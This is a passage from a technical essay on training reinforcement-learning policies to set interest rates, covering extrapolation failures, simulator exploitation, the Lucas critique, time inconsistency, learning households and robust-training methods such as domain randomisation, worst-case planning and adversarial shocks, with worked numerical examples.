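Combinations of extreme deviations are even rarer. If inflation and output vary independently, there is about a 5 percent chance that 25,000 quarters include even one with inflation three standard deviations too high and output three too low. Real economies are more prone to extreme movements. In the second quarter of 2020, for example, United States output fell by about 8 percent, more than ten times its typical quarterly movement in the decades before.

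Even when an extreme quarter occurs, the program learns little from it. In Hinterlang and Tänzer's set-up, a quarter stays in memory while the program simulates the next 10,000 quarters. In that time, the program makes 640,000 draws from memory and draws that quarter about 64 times. The quarter is then removed from memory, and later training can undo whatever the program learned from it.

The policy still has to set a rate in states like these, so it extrapolates. Suppose that training produced a small network which, with output at potential, sets the rate

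i = 4 + 6 × tanh(0.25(π − 2))

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Between 0 and 4 percent inflation, this network stays within a quarter of a point of the Taylor rule. Beyond that range the two separate:

| Inflation | Taylor rule | Network | Real rate under the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| 4% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| 6% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 16.0% | 9.8% | −0.2% |
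| 14% | 22.0% | 10.0% | −4.0% |

Above about 4.6 percent inflation, the network raises its rate by less than inflation rises, which violates the Taylor principle. A researcher who tested both policies only below 4 percent would see almost no difference between them. Networks built from straight-line pieces, another common type, continue in a straight line instead of leveling off, but the slope is whatever the outermost piece had at the end of training, which could be too steep, too flat or even negative.

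The Taylor rule also extrapolates, and the interest rate it prescribes may be wrong. A rate of 22 percent would be a terrible response to a one-off jump in energy prices. But anyone can calculate the prescribed rate before the shock comes and decide not to follow it.

Researchers can check a neural-network policy's responses across its states if it has few inputs. Hinterlang and Tänzer found their policy's odd behaviour in booms by plotting its responses. Two inputs with 50 values each give 2,500 states to check, but ten inputs give about 100 quadrillion, which is too many. Researchers could also train a linear policy, which extrapolates as the Taylor rule does, or start more training episodes in extreme states.

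A learned policy can fail in unfamiliar conditions even when they are easier than those it trained on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained programs on Atari video games and tested them on simplified versions of the same games. Humans cope with such changes, but the programs' performance dropped sharply across several algorithms and network designs. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the programs had relied on shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with success in the training game but don't cause it.

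A policy with three economic inputs has far fewer shortcuts available than one that receives a whole screen, so drops of that size may not occur in policies that set interest rates. But some economic policies do use shortcuts, as Trott and colleagues' pandemic policies did by relying on elapsed time. The Atari result also suggests testing a monetary policy in calmer economies than the one it trained in, as well as in more turbulent ones.

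### Simulator errors that training rewards

Some behaviour earns reward only because the simulator is wrong, and training favours it all the same. Engineers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it in terms of rankings. Put in terms of losses, a simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

Loss of A < loss of B in the simulator, but loss of A > loss of B in reality

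Hinterlang and Tänzer's network-trained linear policy with current inputs similarly switched rank with the inflation-tilting rule between the replay and the 11 other models.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, when the set of possible policies is large, a simulator will rank some worse policy above a better one unless its ranking of all policies matches their ranking in reality, or all policies are equally good in either the simulator or reality. Outside those cases, a simulator's errors can't be limited to rating two policies as equal when one is better. Restricting the choice to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee that the simulator will rank them in the right order.

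The theorem is only about whether such pairs exist. The two policies may differ very little, and training may never come across them. The danger grows with the number of different policies that training can choose from, which is much larger for a neural network than for a rule with two or three coefficients. In the earlier example of ten equally good policies, the apparent winner looked about 0.15 better than it was. With 100 policies the figure would be about 0.25, and with 1,000 about 0.32. Running the simulator for longer doesn't reduce errors that come from its equations, because it repeats them every time.

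In Hinterlang and Tänzer's estimated linear economy, a one-point rate rise that lasts a single quarter adds 0.27 points to output in the next quarter and subtracts only about 0.04 in the one after. A policy that also observed last quarter's rate could learn to exploit this by fighting a slump with short bursts of high interest rates, which no real central bank would expect to work. Hinterlang and Tänzer's policies couldn't learn to do this because they didn't have last quarter's rate as an input, although those trained in the network economy may have exploited its odd link between interest rates and inflation.

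Very large gains are another warning sign. Rawat describes a tax policy that, in a simulator calibrated to real data, achieved a fourfold gain in output per person over the Saez formula and a nineteenfold improvement over the 2022 United States federal tax schedule. A tax reform could hardly produce such gains in a real economy, so the figures probably reflect peculiarities of the simulator.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from robotics. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a neural network that predicts a four-legged robot's next state, then uses that prediction as input for the next one. Hinterlang and Tänzer used their fitted networks the same way. Singh trained walking policies inside many versions of this simulator and tested them in a separate physics model.

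Singh took a published simulator that had produced working policies and briefly trained 18 copies of it on new data from the physics model. All 18 then predicted the robot's movements better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed. None of the simulators he trained from scratch produced a policy that walked, although one predicted a single step ahead more accurately than the original.

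Accuracy one step ahead was even a poor guide to accuracy further ahead. Two training methods that looked better over one step had errors 2.0 and 2.6 times as large as the alternative's after 100 steps. The same can happen in an economy. Suppose 95 percent of an inflation overshoot remains after each quarter, but the simulator uses 90 percent. For a three-point overshoot, the simulator predicts 2.70 points after one quarter, when the actual figure is 2.85. After five years, it predicts 0.4 points, when the actual figure is 1.1. Hinterlang and Tänzer judged their simulators by errors one quarter ahead, where a mistake like this barely shows.

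*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem in four simulated control tasks, such as swinging a pole upright. Policies trained in a standard learned simulator failed to perform meaningfully in three of the four. When the simulator was trained on data collected with the policy being trained, results were nearly optimal in all four. This took a million steps in the real task, which would be 250,000 years for a central bank that sets its rate once a quarter.

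Exploitation isn't inevitable. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual returns for a program that plans with a learned simulator, and finds only small differences in the one task it examines. It suggests this is likely because the program looks only a short way ahead and makes a new plan at every step. A central bank can also revise its plan every quarter, but it has to look further ahead because interest rates take a year or more to have their effect.

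The failure rates themselves don't carry over to economics. Singh studied one robot with one gait on flat ground, entirely in simulation. A robot can fall over within a second of a few bad commands, while a central bank usually has several quarters to notice a mistake. Many different interest-rate rules also give similar losses. But Singh could check his policies in a physics model, and economists have no equally trusted model for checking theirs. Even his small recording held 10,000 time steps, while Hinterlang and Tänzer built their simulators from 80 quarters of data.

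### The same readings in a different economy

When the relationships between economic variables change, the central bank may see nothing unusual in its data at first. The same 5 percent inflation can require a mild response if people expect it to pass and a severe one if they expect it to last.

In Flak's simplest economy, the central bank cares only about inflation, and its best response to inflation is 3.5ϑ, where ϑ is the share of the current deviation that people expect to persist. Suppose ϑ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the central bank can't tell which. With inflation at 5 percent, the best rate is 6.1 percent if ϑ is 0.2 and 12.4 percent if it is 0.8. A program trained on both cases learns to set the average, 9.25 percent. Inflation then moves toward 0.7 percent if expectations are well anchored (ϑ = 0.2) and 3.3 percent if they aren't (ϑ = 0.8), missing the 2 percent target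 in both cases.

A larger network or more training wouldn't help, because the inputs are identical. A fixed rule with the same inputs has the same problem. The Taylor rule gives 8.5 percent in both cases.

The best reply is to give the policy a memory, because the two economies behave differently over time. This makes the task a partially observed Markov decision process. As Rawat explains, the program can't observe the true state, so it bases its actions on its past observations, often using a network that carries information from one period to the next. In the example, the next quarter's inflation gives some evidence, but random shocks in Flak's economy typically move inflation by about 2.5 points, so a guess based on that quarter alone would be wrong about 30 percent of the time. The central bank would need several quarters to be reasonably sure, and would set the wrong rate in the meantime.

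There is little evidence on how much memory helps. Rawat tested it in a game where each member of a crowd tries to stay close to the others while a hidden force pushes them all. He measured how much a single member could gain by switching to the best possible policy. The gain was 60 when the crowd's policy had memory and 87 when it didn't, with standard errors of 4 and 16. The smaller gain suggests that memory helps, but the difference could be partly chance, and he notes that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

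A memory also helps only if training included both economies. If expectations were always well anchored in training, the program was never rewarded for detecting when they aren't. Economists can build possible changes they know about into the simulator, but not changes that nobody has thought of.

### Costs that the reward leaves out

The usual loss function includes inflation, the output gap and sometimes changes in the interest rate. It leaves out bank failures, bankruptcies and who loses their job. In normal times these may move roughly in line with output, so leaving them out does little harm, but they may not do so in a crisis.

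*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of a central bank that learns an interest-rate rule by maximising a welfare criterion over simulated economic paths. How much crises affect the training depends only on how often the simulator produces them and how heavily the criterion penalises them. If either is zero, crises have no effect on the learned rule.

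Suppose that keeping interest rates low reduces the ordinary loss by 0.1 a quarter but raises the chance of a banking crisis from 0.5 to 0.75 percent a quarter. If a crisis adds the equivalent of 60 units of loss, the extra risk raises the expected loss by 0.15 a quarter, which outweighs the reduction from low rates. A policy trained in a simulator without banks would keep rates low anyway. Changing the weights on inflation and output wouldn't fix this, because the simulator still couldn't produce a banking crisis.

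Singh's data had a similar gap. The robot he recorded never fell, so the simulators he trained on that data had no examples of a fall to learn from. A policy trained in such a simulator encounters a fall only when the simulator predicts one, which may be one reason why policies from the simulators he trained from scratch either fell or stood still in the physics model. Similarly, Hinterlang and Tänzer's data stop in mid-2007, just before the financial crisis, so the program could not learn from their simulators how to avoid a banking collapse.

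*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a faulty simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, some faulty reward would too, but the reverse doesn't always hold. Researchers had already shown that for a short list of policies, there is almost always a simplified reward that never reverses the true order, but no such guarantee exists for simulators. The guarantee for rewards offers some comfort to a central bank comparing a handful of rules, but it doesn't show whether inflation and the output gap make up a safe reward.

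Fixed rules leave out the same costs. The Taylor rule has no term for bank failures, and neither does the loss function economists usually use to optimise its coefficients. In practice, policymakers can compensate by overruling the formula, as the Federal Reserve's departure from Taylor's in 1987 suggests. They could also overrule a learned policy, but it's harder to know when to if nobody can explain the rate it produced.

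### When people respond to the policy

The Lucas critique, which goes back to Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), rests on the idea that people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government or central bank to do.

Suppose a central bank has always fought inflation firmly, and a regression on its history finds that 80 percent of any overshoot survives into the next quarter. A program trained in a simulator that uses this equation will treat the 80 percent as fixed, whatever the bank does. If the bank leaves a three-point overshoot alone, the simulator predicts a total inflation loss of 12.5, which may seem smaller than the loss from a recession. But the share was only 80 percent because companies expected the bank to act. If they learn that it won't, and the share rises to 95 percent, the loss is 46.

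A new policy can also do better than it did in training. If it is firmer than the old one, inflation may die out faster than the simulator predicts. Modest changes to a familiar rule shift people's behaviour less than radical ones do. This favours fixed rules with a long history over learned policies whose low loss comes from doing something new.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott added a second problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The best plan today may include promises that the central bank will no longer want to keep when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency. In a standard illustration, output rises above potential by one point for each point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. The central bank wants inflation of 2 percent, but it also wants output to be 2 percent above potential:

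Loss = 0.5(π − 2)² + 0.5(y − 2)²

| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank promises 2% and keeps its promise | 2% | 2% | 0 | 2 |
| The bank promises 2% and then surprises everyone | 2% | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| People know that the bank will try to surprise them | 4% | 4% | 0 | 4 |

Once people expect 2 percent inflation, the central bank does best to deliver 3 percent. But people who understand this will expect 4 percent, because that is the only rate at which the bank gains nothing from a surprise. Inflation therefore ends up higher, with no extra output.

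A program trained with simulated people who always expect 2 percent inflation would learn to produce 3 percent, with a loss of 1. If the central bank froze that policy and used it, people would come to expect 3 percent, and the loss would rise to 2.5. If the bank instead kept retraining the policy on new data, inflation would rise to 3.5 percent and eventually to 4. Freezing the policy is therefore useful as a commitment. In principle a frozen neural network can do this as well as the Taylor rule, but people have to believe that the bank will stick to it, and they can check that far more easily for a rule with two coefficients than for a network with thousands.

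The temptation disappears in this example if the central bank aims for an output gap of zero, as it does in the loss functions of most interest-rate studies. It returns at the zero lower bound, where a central bank can help the economy by promising to keep rates low after the slump ends.

### Why forward-looking people upset the standard method

Reinforcement learning normally treats the economy as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Forward-looking households break this assumption. In Chen and colleagues' model, for example, a household with rational expectations decides how much to spend by comparing this quarter with the next, given the interest rate and the inflation it expects. Its spending today therefore depends on what the central bank will do later.

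Two policies can take the same action in the same state and still produce different results. For example, policies A and B both set a rate of zero today, but next quarter A will keep it there and B will raise it to 2 percent, after which they are identical. If inflation stays the same and each point on the real rate lowers a quarter's spending by half a point relative to what people expect to spend the following quarter, output next quarter will be one point higher under A. Output today will also be one point higher under A, because people who expect to spend more next quarter already spend more now.

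When simulated people react to the policy, the value of an action changes whenever the policy does, even for actions and states unrelated to the change. The program therefore can't treat that value as a fixed number to estimate gradually. Stored data from past quarters also becomes misleading, because the simulated people were reacting to earlier versions of the policy.

A program that picks the best action from each state onwards will also break promises. If the central bank promises a low rate, by next quarter the benefit of having made the promise is in the past, and only the drawbacks of keeping the rate low remain. Simulated people with rational expectations will expect the program to break its promise. Economists can fix this by adding the central bank's outstanding promises to the state, so that breaking one counts as a loss. They can also compare whole rules, each in an economy whose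 people know the rule, as Levin and colleagues and Deák and colleagues did. That works well for a formula with three coefficients, but it gives up the step-by-step learning that makes it practical to train a large network.

Flak's simulator and the fitted economies of Hinterlang and Tänzer avoid these difficulties because no one in them anticipates the central bank's policy. The standard method therefore works, but the Lucas critique fully applies.

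### Households that learn under an announced rule

The Bank of England study by Chen and colleagues, published in September 2025, drops rational expectations, which may credit people with too much knowledge. In its model, the central bank follows a fixed Taylor-type rule, and the learner is a household, represented by neural networks, that chooses how much to spend, save and work. Moll (2025) explains in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* that such learners learn directly from experience, without first working out how the economy functions.

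The economy has two resting points, as in the earlier example of the Taylor rule with a floor. One is the inflation target, here 4 percent a year, and the other is inflation of 0.56 percent. Near the target the rule obeys the Taylor principle, and near the lower point it doesn't. What happens around each point also depends on taxes, which may or may not rise enough with government debt to keep the government solvent. This gives four cases:

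| Rule obeys the Taylor principle | Taxes rise enough with debt | Economy near the resting point under rational expectations | Reached by least-squares learners | Reached by the neural-network household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One stable path | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Explosive | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Many possible paths | No | Yes |
| No | No | One stable path | Yes | Yes |

Households in an older literature are least-squares learners. They estimate average inflation and debt from past data and already know the best response to their own forecasts. They can reach an equilibrium only if it is locally stable, meaning that the economy returns to it after a small disturbance. The neural-network household reached all four equilibria. Chen and colleagues infer that an economy could end up in more states than economists had thought, and that any of these combinations of policies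 could become entrenched if households spend long enough near it.

This result depended on the researchers stopping the learning by hand, fixing each of the household's choices as soon as it came within 0.01 percent of the equilibrium value. In a run of the first-row case without this intervention, the household reached the equilibrium after about 750,000 steps, then drifted away and moved around it in long cycles. These local experiments also restricted the household's choices to within about 1 percent of the equilibrium. The learning worked only after the researchers had cut the software's standard learning rate by a factor of 10,000. Because one learner stands for everyone, its own spending determines inflation, whereas a real household's spending has no noticeable effect on it.

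When the household could explore a region containing both steady states, it settled at the inflation target whether or not taxes responded enough to debt, even though the low-inflation state would have given it slightly higher utility. This result favours the Taylor principle, which seems to pull the economy towards the target from far away. But learning took between 5 and 10 million steps, and was faster when taxes did respond to debt.

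If each step represented three months for one household, even 750,000 steps would take almost 190,000 years. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing by the number of households, assuming everyone learns from everyone else's experience. A million households would then need less than three months. The actual time must lie between these figures, since people learn from some of their neighbours but not from the whole country.

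A central bank that announces any rule, fixed or learned, therefore needs to know how long people take to learn what the rule means for them and what inflation does in the meantime, as well as whether the rule is stable near the target. People can read a simple rule instead of having to infer it from years of interest rates, whereas announcing a neural network would tell them very little. A simple rule's average loss doesn't measure this advantage.

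### Training with people who adapt

One answer to the Lucas critique is to let the simulated people learn alongside the policy. Rawat divides research on learned policies into two groups, one in which citizens adapt to the planner and one in which the planner faces a fixed economy. Zheng and colleagues' tax planner is in the first group, while the interest-rate studies by Hinterlang and Tänzer and by Wang and colleagues are in the second. The Lucas critique therefore applies most strongly to the learned policies that most resemble the Taylor rule.

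*ADAGE* (2025) offers a general framework for the first approach. In an inner layer, simulated people learn how to behave in their environment. In an outer layer, a second learner adjusts that environment, for instance by changing the government's policy, and the people adapt again. This helps to mitigate the Lucas critique, as the paper claims, because people's responses to policy come out of the simulation. But the researcher still has to assume what those people want, what they can observe and how fast they learn.

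Economists have reason to distrust simulated people because they could learn almost any behaviour. In *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025) therefore checked theirs against known results. Households in their model choose how much to spend and work, and a single company turns their savings and labour into output. With one household, the learned behaviour matches the textbook business-cycle model. With many identical households, it matches the Krusell–Smith model, a standard economy in which people differ in wealth and employment because of luck. The model can also include households that differ from the start.

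Learning households can also behave more like real ones than fully rational households do. Rawat describes a model of households that learn about their income from experience. In real data, unemployed people who previously had few assets spend about 50 percent of a stimulus payment, while those who previously had more spend about 34 percent, even when neither group is short of credit. The simulated households showed a gap of roughly the same size. Rational expectations and borrowing limits could not produce both this gap and the lasting effect of past unemployment on spending, which also appears in the data.

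Training time used to be a serious obstacle, because the households must learn again after every change of policy. If that takes three hours, a thousand changes take 125 days. Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues (2026), in *JaxMARL-BC*, rebuilt the model by Gabriele and colleagues so that it trains 75 to 724 times faster, which would cut the time for a thousand changes to roughly four to 40 hours. Their version runs with up to 200,000 households.

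Each household's environment keeps changing as the others learn, and speed doesn't solve this problem. Montagnani and colleagues point out that guarantees for a single learner no longer hold, and Gabriele and colleagues call predicting when such groups converge a challenging open problem. In a model Rawat describes, 100 consumers, 10 companies and a government learn together, and training can end in several qualitatively different outcomes. A policy that works well in one outcome might fail in another, so researchers would have to test it against several separately trained populations.

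Researchers also can't yet use these business-cycle models to train a monetary policy. The version by Gabriele and colleagues has no central bank, and Montagnani and colleagues describe existing work on monetary policy as proofs of concept. Rawat reports that a related method solved a model with sticky prices and forward-looking companies in about three minutes. But its learners are households, so it computes how they behave under a given policy, not which policy is best.

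Simulated people also adapt to the simulator's quirks. In one experiment Rawat describes, households with a memory learned to tell when their episode was about to end and spent their savings just before it did, which pushed interest rates up and wages down. A central bank trained alongside them would learn to prepare for a spending boom caused only by the end of the simulation.

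## Training a policy to withstand unfamiliar shocks

Researchers can't train a policy on a shock they haven't thought of, but they can train it on a range of economies instead of only the one they consider most likely. Engineers have developed several ways to do this, mainly for robots. Economists have hardly tried these methods on interest rates, and Rawat doesn't describe any monetary-policy study in his survey as using them.

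A small example shows what each method can achieve. Let x be the deviation of inflation from target, and suppose that next quarter's deviation is

x′ = (a − 0.4φ)x + shock

where φ is the number of points by which the central bank raises its rate for each point of deviation, and a is the share of the deviation that would carry over if the bank left its rate alone. This is Flak's simplest economy in a shorter form. A value of 0.2 for a corresponds to well-anchored expectations, and 1.4 to expectations that have lost their anchor completely.

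The bracket is the persistence of inflation. If it lies between −1 and 1, deviations die out, and the long-run variance of inflation is the variance of the shocks divided by one minus the square of the bracket. Setting the variance of the shocks to 1 gives:

| Response φ | Persistence if a = 0.2 | Variance | Persistence if a = 1.4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.2 | explodes |
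| 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.19 | 0.8 | 2.78 |
| 2.0 | −0.6 | 1.56 | 0.6 | 1.56 |
| 3.5 | −1.2 | explodes | 0 | 1.00 |

A response of 0.5 is optimal in the first, familiar economy but unstable in the second. A response of 2 is stable in both, but it makes inflation in the first economy vary 56 percent more than necessary. That response is itself a fixed rule, which an economist could work out by hand. Its robustness comes from considering both economies, not from training. Taylor's coefficient of 1.5 is also stable in both. To do better than these fixed rules, a policy would have to identify which economy it is in.

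### Randomising the simulator

Parameter randomisation, which engineers call domain randomisation, changes the simulator while the policy trains:

1. The researcher chooses a range and a probability distribution for each uncertain parameter.
2. At the start of each episode, the program draws a value for each parameter and keeps it until the episode ends.
3. The policy sets interest rates without seeing those values.
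4. The program adjusts the policy to raise its average reward over many episodes.

The best constant response depends on how often each economy appears. If each appears in half of the episodes, and the episodes are long, the best response is 2. If the second economy appears in only one episode in ten, the best response is about 1.5, which trades some safety for better performance in the more common economy.

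Step 2 matters too. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025), which studies linear systems with a quadratic loss, the engineering counterpart of linear economies, compares this method with drawing new values at every time step. It notes that redrawing at every step gives robustness mainly in an average sense. In the example, if the program redrew *a* each quarter, with a one-in-ten chance of 1.4, the best response would be only 0.8. A run of bad quarters would be rare in training, so the policy would barely prepare for one. But if *a* stayed at 1.4, persistence under that response would be 1.08 and inflation would explode.

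A wider range protects against more economies but makes the policy worse in each of them. If the researcher wants to cover values of a from 0.2 to 2, the response with the lowest worst-case variance is 2.75, and inflation in the familiar economy varies more than five times as much as necessary. If the range is 2 or more wide, no constant response is stable across all of it. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off for car engines and transmissions, where a wider range also makes the policy harder to train and potentially more conservative. In the central bank example, a more conservative policy responds more strongly to inflation, whereas a conservative policy for a robot is usually gentle.

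*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that randomisation helps only if the real system lies within or near the range used in training, and that implausible combinations of parameters can teach the policy the wrong behaviour. Economists can avoid many such combinations by drawing all parameters together from their estimated joint distribution, as Deák and colleagues did for a fixed rule. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes a variant in which engineers start with a narrow range and widen it as the policy improves. In the example, training might start with *a* between 0.1 and 0.3 and reach 1.4 only after the policy performed well in the easier cases.

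*GzDRL* (2026) measured the benefit on a simulated drone that balances a pole. One policy trained with fixed parameters, and the other with masses, inertia and motor delays that varied by up to 10 percent either way. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, the varied-parameter policy averaged 643 and the fixed-parameter policy 440, although the varied-parameter policy had scored slightly lower in training (398 against 428). The fixed-parameter policy did about as well in these tests as in training, so the variation doesn't seem to have hurt it much. Part of the other policy's lead may therefore come from something other than robustness.

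In economics, Trott and colleagues varied their pandemic simulator only after training, to test the finished policies. Varying it during training would have required a small change to the same code.

### Training on several rival models

Randomising parameters doesn't change a model's equations, which may themselves be wrong. To guard against this, a researcher can train the policy in several models, picking one at random for each episode and giving more credible models a higher chance of being picked. The policy can then use only inputs that every model contains. For example, a policy trained in one model with banks and one without can't take bank lending as an input, unless the researcher finds a substitute for it in the second model.

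Dubey and colleagues plan to test whether a language model trained in several simulators does better in unfamiliar ones than a language model trained in only one. They expect that it will, but not that the method will remove the problem of wrong economic models. Until they report results, the best evidence that using several economic models helps comes from fixed rules, such as the one Deák and colleagues optimised over three such models.

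When the simulated people understand the policy, comparing policies takes a lot of computation because the researcher has to solve each model again for every policy tried. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* describes a faster method. The researcher solves the model for a sample of policies and parameter values, then trains a fast approximation, called a surrogate, to predict the results for the rest. The search then takes little computation, where it would otherwise have needed thousands of full solutions. One application derives carbon-tax rules that are robust to uncertainty about both the climate and the economy. As with other simulators, a search can exploit the surrogate's errors, so the researcher should check the winning policy in the original models.

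### Planning for the worst economy

Averages require probabilities, and economists may have no sound basis for saying that expectations have a one-in-ten chance of losing their anchor. A robust Markov decision process requires only a set of possibilities. It defines the value of a state s as

V(s) = max over u of min over p in P(s, u) of [r(s, u) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′)]

Here u is the action, r the reward and γ the discount factor. P(s, u) is the set of probability distributions for the next state, s′, that the researcher considers possible. For each action, the program finds the distribution that gives the worst result, then picks the action whose worst result is least bad.

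Suppose that inflation is 5 points above target in the two-economy example. A response of 0.5 gives an expected deviation next quarter of 0 points in the first economy and 6 in the second. A response of 2 gives −3 and 3, and a response of 3.5 gives −6 and 0. The largest deviations under the three responses are therefore 6, 3 and 6 points in size, so the program chooses 2, however unlikely the second economy is. If the second economy's probability is one in ten, the average variance is 16 percent higher with a response of 2 than with a response of 1.5.

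The formula assumes that the worst distribution can be different for every state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. Without it, the problem can become too hard to solve in practice. But it also means planning for an economy that changes every quarter in whatever way does the most harm, which is more pessimistic than planning for one that is unknown but constant. In the two-economy example, both approaches happen to give the same answer.

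Economists had a version of this idea before computer scientists wrote down the formula above. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control, a branch of engineering, to economic decisions. In their 2001 formulation, a decision-maker has one reference model, p₀, but suspects that it is wrong. An imaginary opponent replaces it with a more harmful model, q, and pays a price for the change:

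max over policies of min over q of [expected return under q + θ × KL(q, p₀)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much q differs from p₀, and θ is the penalty per unit of divergence. A low θ lets the opponent distort the model with little penalty, so the resulting policy is more cautious. Rawat explains that using this penalty leads to the same calculation as a robust Markov decision process whose set contains all models within a given divergence of p₀.

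The opponent's best choice is to multiply the probability of each outcome by e^(−V/θ), where V is the discounted value of that outcome, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives a slump a 10 percent chance, and a slump is worth 10 units less than normal times. With θ at 10, the policy acts as if the chance were 23 percent, and with θ at 5, as if it were 45 percent. One way to choose θ is to ask how easily a statistician could tell the distorted model from the reference model with the available data. The central bank then guards mainly against models it can't rule out with its own data.

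However, these distortions only multiply the reference model's probabilities, so if that model gives a banking crisis zero probability, every distortion of it does too. Other measures of distance allow outcomes that the reference model excludes, but the researcher still has to include a state that represents them.

Rawat tested the method on a household that decides how much to save. He designed policies for a favourable distribution of income, with an average of 3.8, then evaluated them when the average fell to 2.4. Returns closer to zero are better:

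| Policy | Return with expected incomes | Return with lower incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −4.94 | −8.69 |
| Robust, θ = 5 | −4.94 | −8.67 |
| Robust, θ = 2 | −4.95 | −8.49 |
| Designed for the lower incomes | −5.47 | −7.61 |

The more cautious robust policy saves more and loses almost nothing when incomes are as expected. After the income distribution changed, it recovered only about a fifth of what a household would gain by knowing the new distribution, though the change was much larger than the policy was designed to withstand. Rawat computed each robust policy by exact calculation and by Q-learning, and both methods gave identical saving decisions. All of the extra robustness therefore came from the worst-case objective, as in the two-economy example.

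### An opponent that learns to choose the shocks

Finding the exact worst case for every state is impractical in a large simulator, so adversarial training uses a second learner. The first learner sets the interest rate, and the second chooses shocks within a set limit and earns a reward whenever the first loses. The researcher trains them in turn, keeping one fixed while the other improves. Pinto and colleagues introduced the method for robots in 2017, and Rawat reports that their policies moved from simulation to physical robots more reliably than policies trained the standard way. The method doesn't guarantee a robust policy, though, because a stronger opponent than the one in training might still find a weakness.

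The opponent's budget determines what the policy learns to withstand. Suppose the opponent can add or subtract up to one point of inflation each quarter in the first economy. If the policy's response is 0.5, the opponent can never push inflation more than one point from target, but a response of 2 lets it push inflation 2.5 points away by switching direction every quarter. Training would therefore settle on 0.5, which fails in the second economy, so exposing a policy to large, hostile shocks is no substitute for training it on changes in the economy's relationships.

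The result is different if the opponent's budget grows with the deviation. A shock of 1.2x turns the first economy into the second, so an opponent allowed shocks of that size can imitate a loss of anchoring. To protect against structural change, a researcher has to let the budget grow this way, but limit it enough to avoid training the policy for absurd economies.

Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Khundadze and Semmler used for the euro area, has some built-in protection because it rewards varied choices, which is mathematically equivalent to preparing for errors in the reward function. Protecting against errors in the model of the economy would require a further penalty. No published interest-rate policy appears to have been trained against an opponent that chooses the shocks.

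### Inferring the current economy

A response of 2 is a compromise between the two economies. A policy given the value of *a* could reduce the variance from 1.56 to 1 in either one. A policy with a memory can estimate *a* by comparing each quarter's inflation with its forecast. Whether it achieves a lower variance than the compromise depends on how quickly it estimates *a* and how it responds to inflation in the meantime.

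Suppose the economy is the second one, inflation is 5 points above target and no further shocks arrive:

| Policy | Deviation in the next four quarters | Sum of squared deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Response of 2 throughout | 3, 1.8, 1.1, 0.6 | 14 |
| Starts at 0.5, identifies the economy after one quarter | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 36 |
| Starts at 0.5, identifies it after two quarters | 6, 7.2, 0, 0 | 88 |
| Starts at 2, identifies it after one quarter | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 9 |
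| Starts at 2, identifies it after two quarters | 3, 1.8, 0, 0 | 12 |

A policy that starts from the robust response does better than the fixed rule even if it takes two quarters to recognize that the economy has changed, whereas a policy that assumes the familiar economy until it detects a change does worse than the rule even if it takes only one.

Inflation far from target gives the clearest evidence of which economy the policy is in. If shocks have a standard deviation of one point and inflation is five points above target, one quarter of data is almost always enough to identify the economy. If inflation is one point above target, a guess based on one quarter is wrong 27 percent of the time. A central bank that keeps inflation steady therefore learns little about how the economy would behave if it stopped doing so.

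Randomised training can make this worse. If a never changes within an episode, the policy learns to treat old evidence as permanently valid. After 40 quiet quarters in the first economy, the evidence would typically favour a = 0.2 by more than a trillion to one. If a then rose to 1.4 and the bank kept its response at 0.5, it would take roughly six quarters of new data to outweigh that evidence, and inflation would typically be about 5 points from target by then. If training had included a 2 percent chance of a switch each quarter, the policy would never assign more than about 98 percent probability to a = 0.2, and roughly three quarters of new data would be enough to outweigh the earlier evidence.

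Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in financial markets in *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity*. In one example, an investor doesn't know an asset's average return, which switches from high to low halfway through. A policy designed for a constant average invested heavily before the switch and was slow to cut its position afterwards. A policy designed for a drifting average invested less and earned less before the switch, but it adjusted faster and ended with more money. They then trained policies to hedge, which means trading to offset possible losses on a financial contract. Policies trained with uncertainty that persisted did better on real market data than policies trained with uncertainty that faded over time.

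This is the strongest recent evidence from an economic setting, but an investor's trades in these simulators don't move prices, while a central bank's interest rate does affect inflation. The bank therefore has to distinguish the effects of its own decisions from those of a change in the economy. Wang and colleagues tested two relevant methods on monetary policy, one that tracks uncertainty about its own value estimates and one designed for hidden states, and neither beat a simple tabular method. But the coefficients of their simulator never changed, so the experiment didn't test whether either method could detect a change in the economy.

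Updating a policy while it is in use would let its parameters change, but this needs far more data than an economy provides. A policy with fixed parameters can still change its behaviour if it has a memory, and researchers can run it through thousands of simulated histories before anyone uses it.

### A fixed rule with a limited correction

A more modest design keeps a fixed rule and lets training adjust it within a limit:

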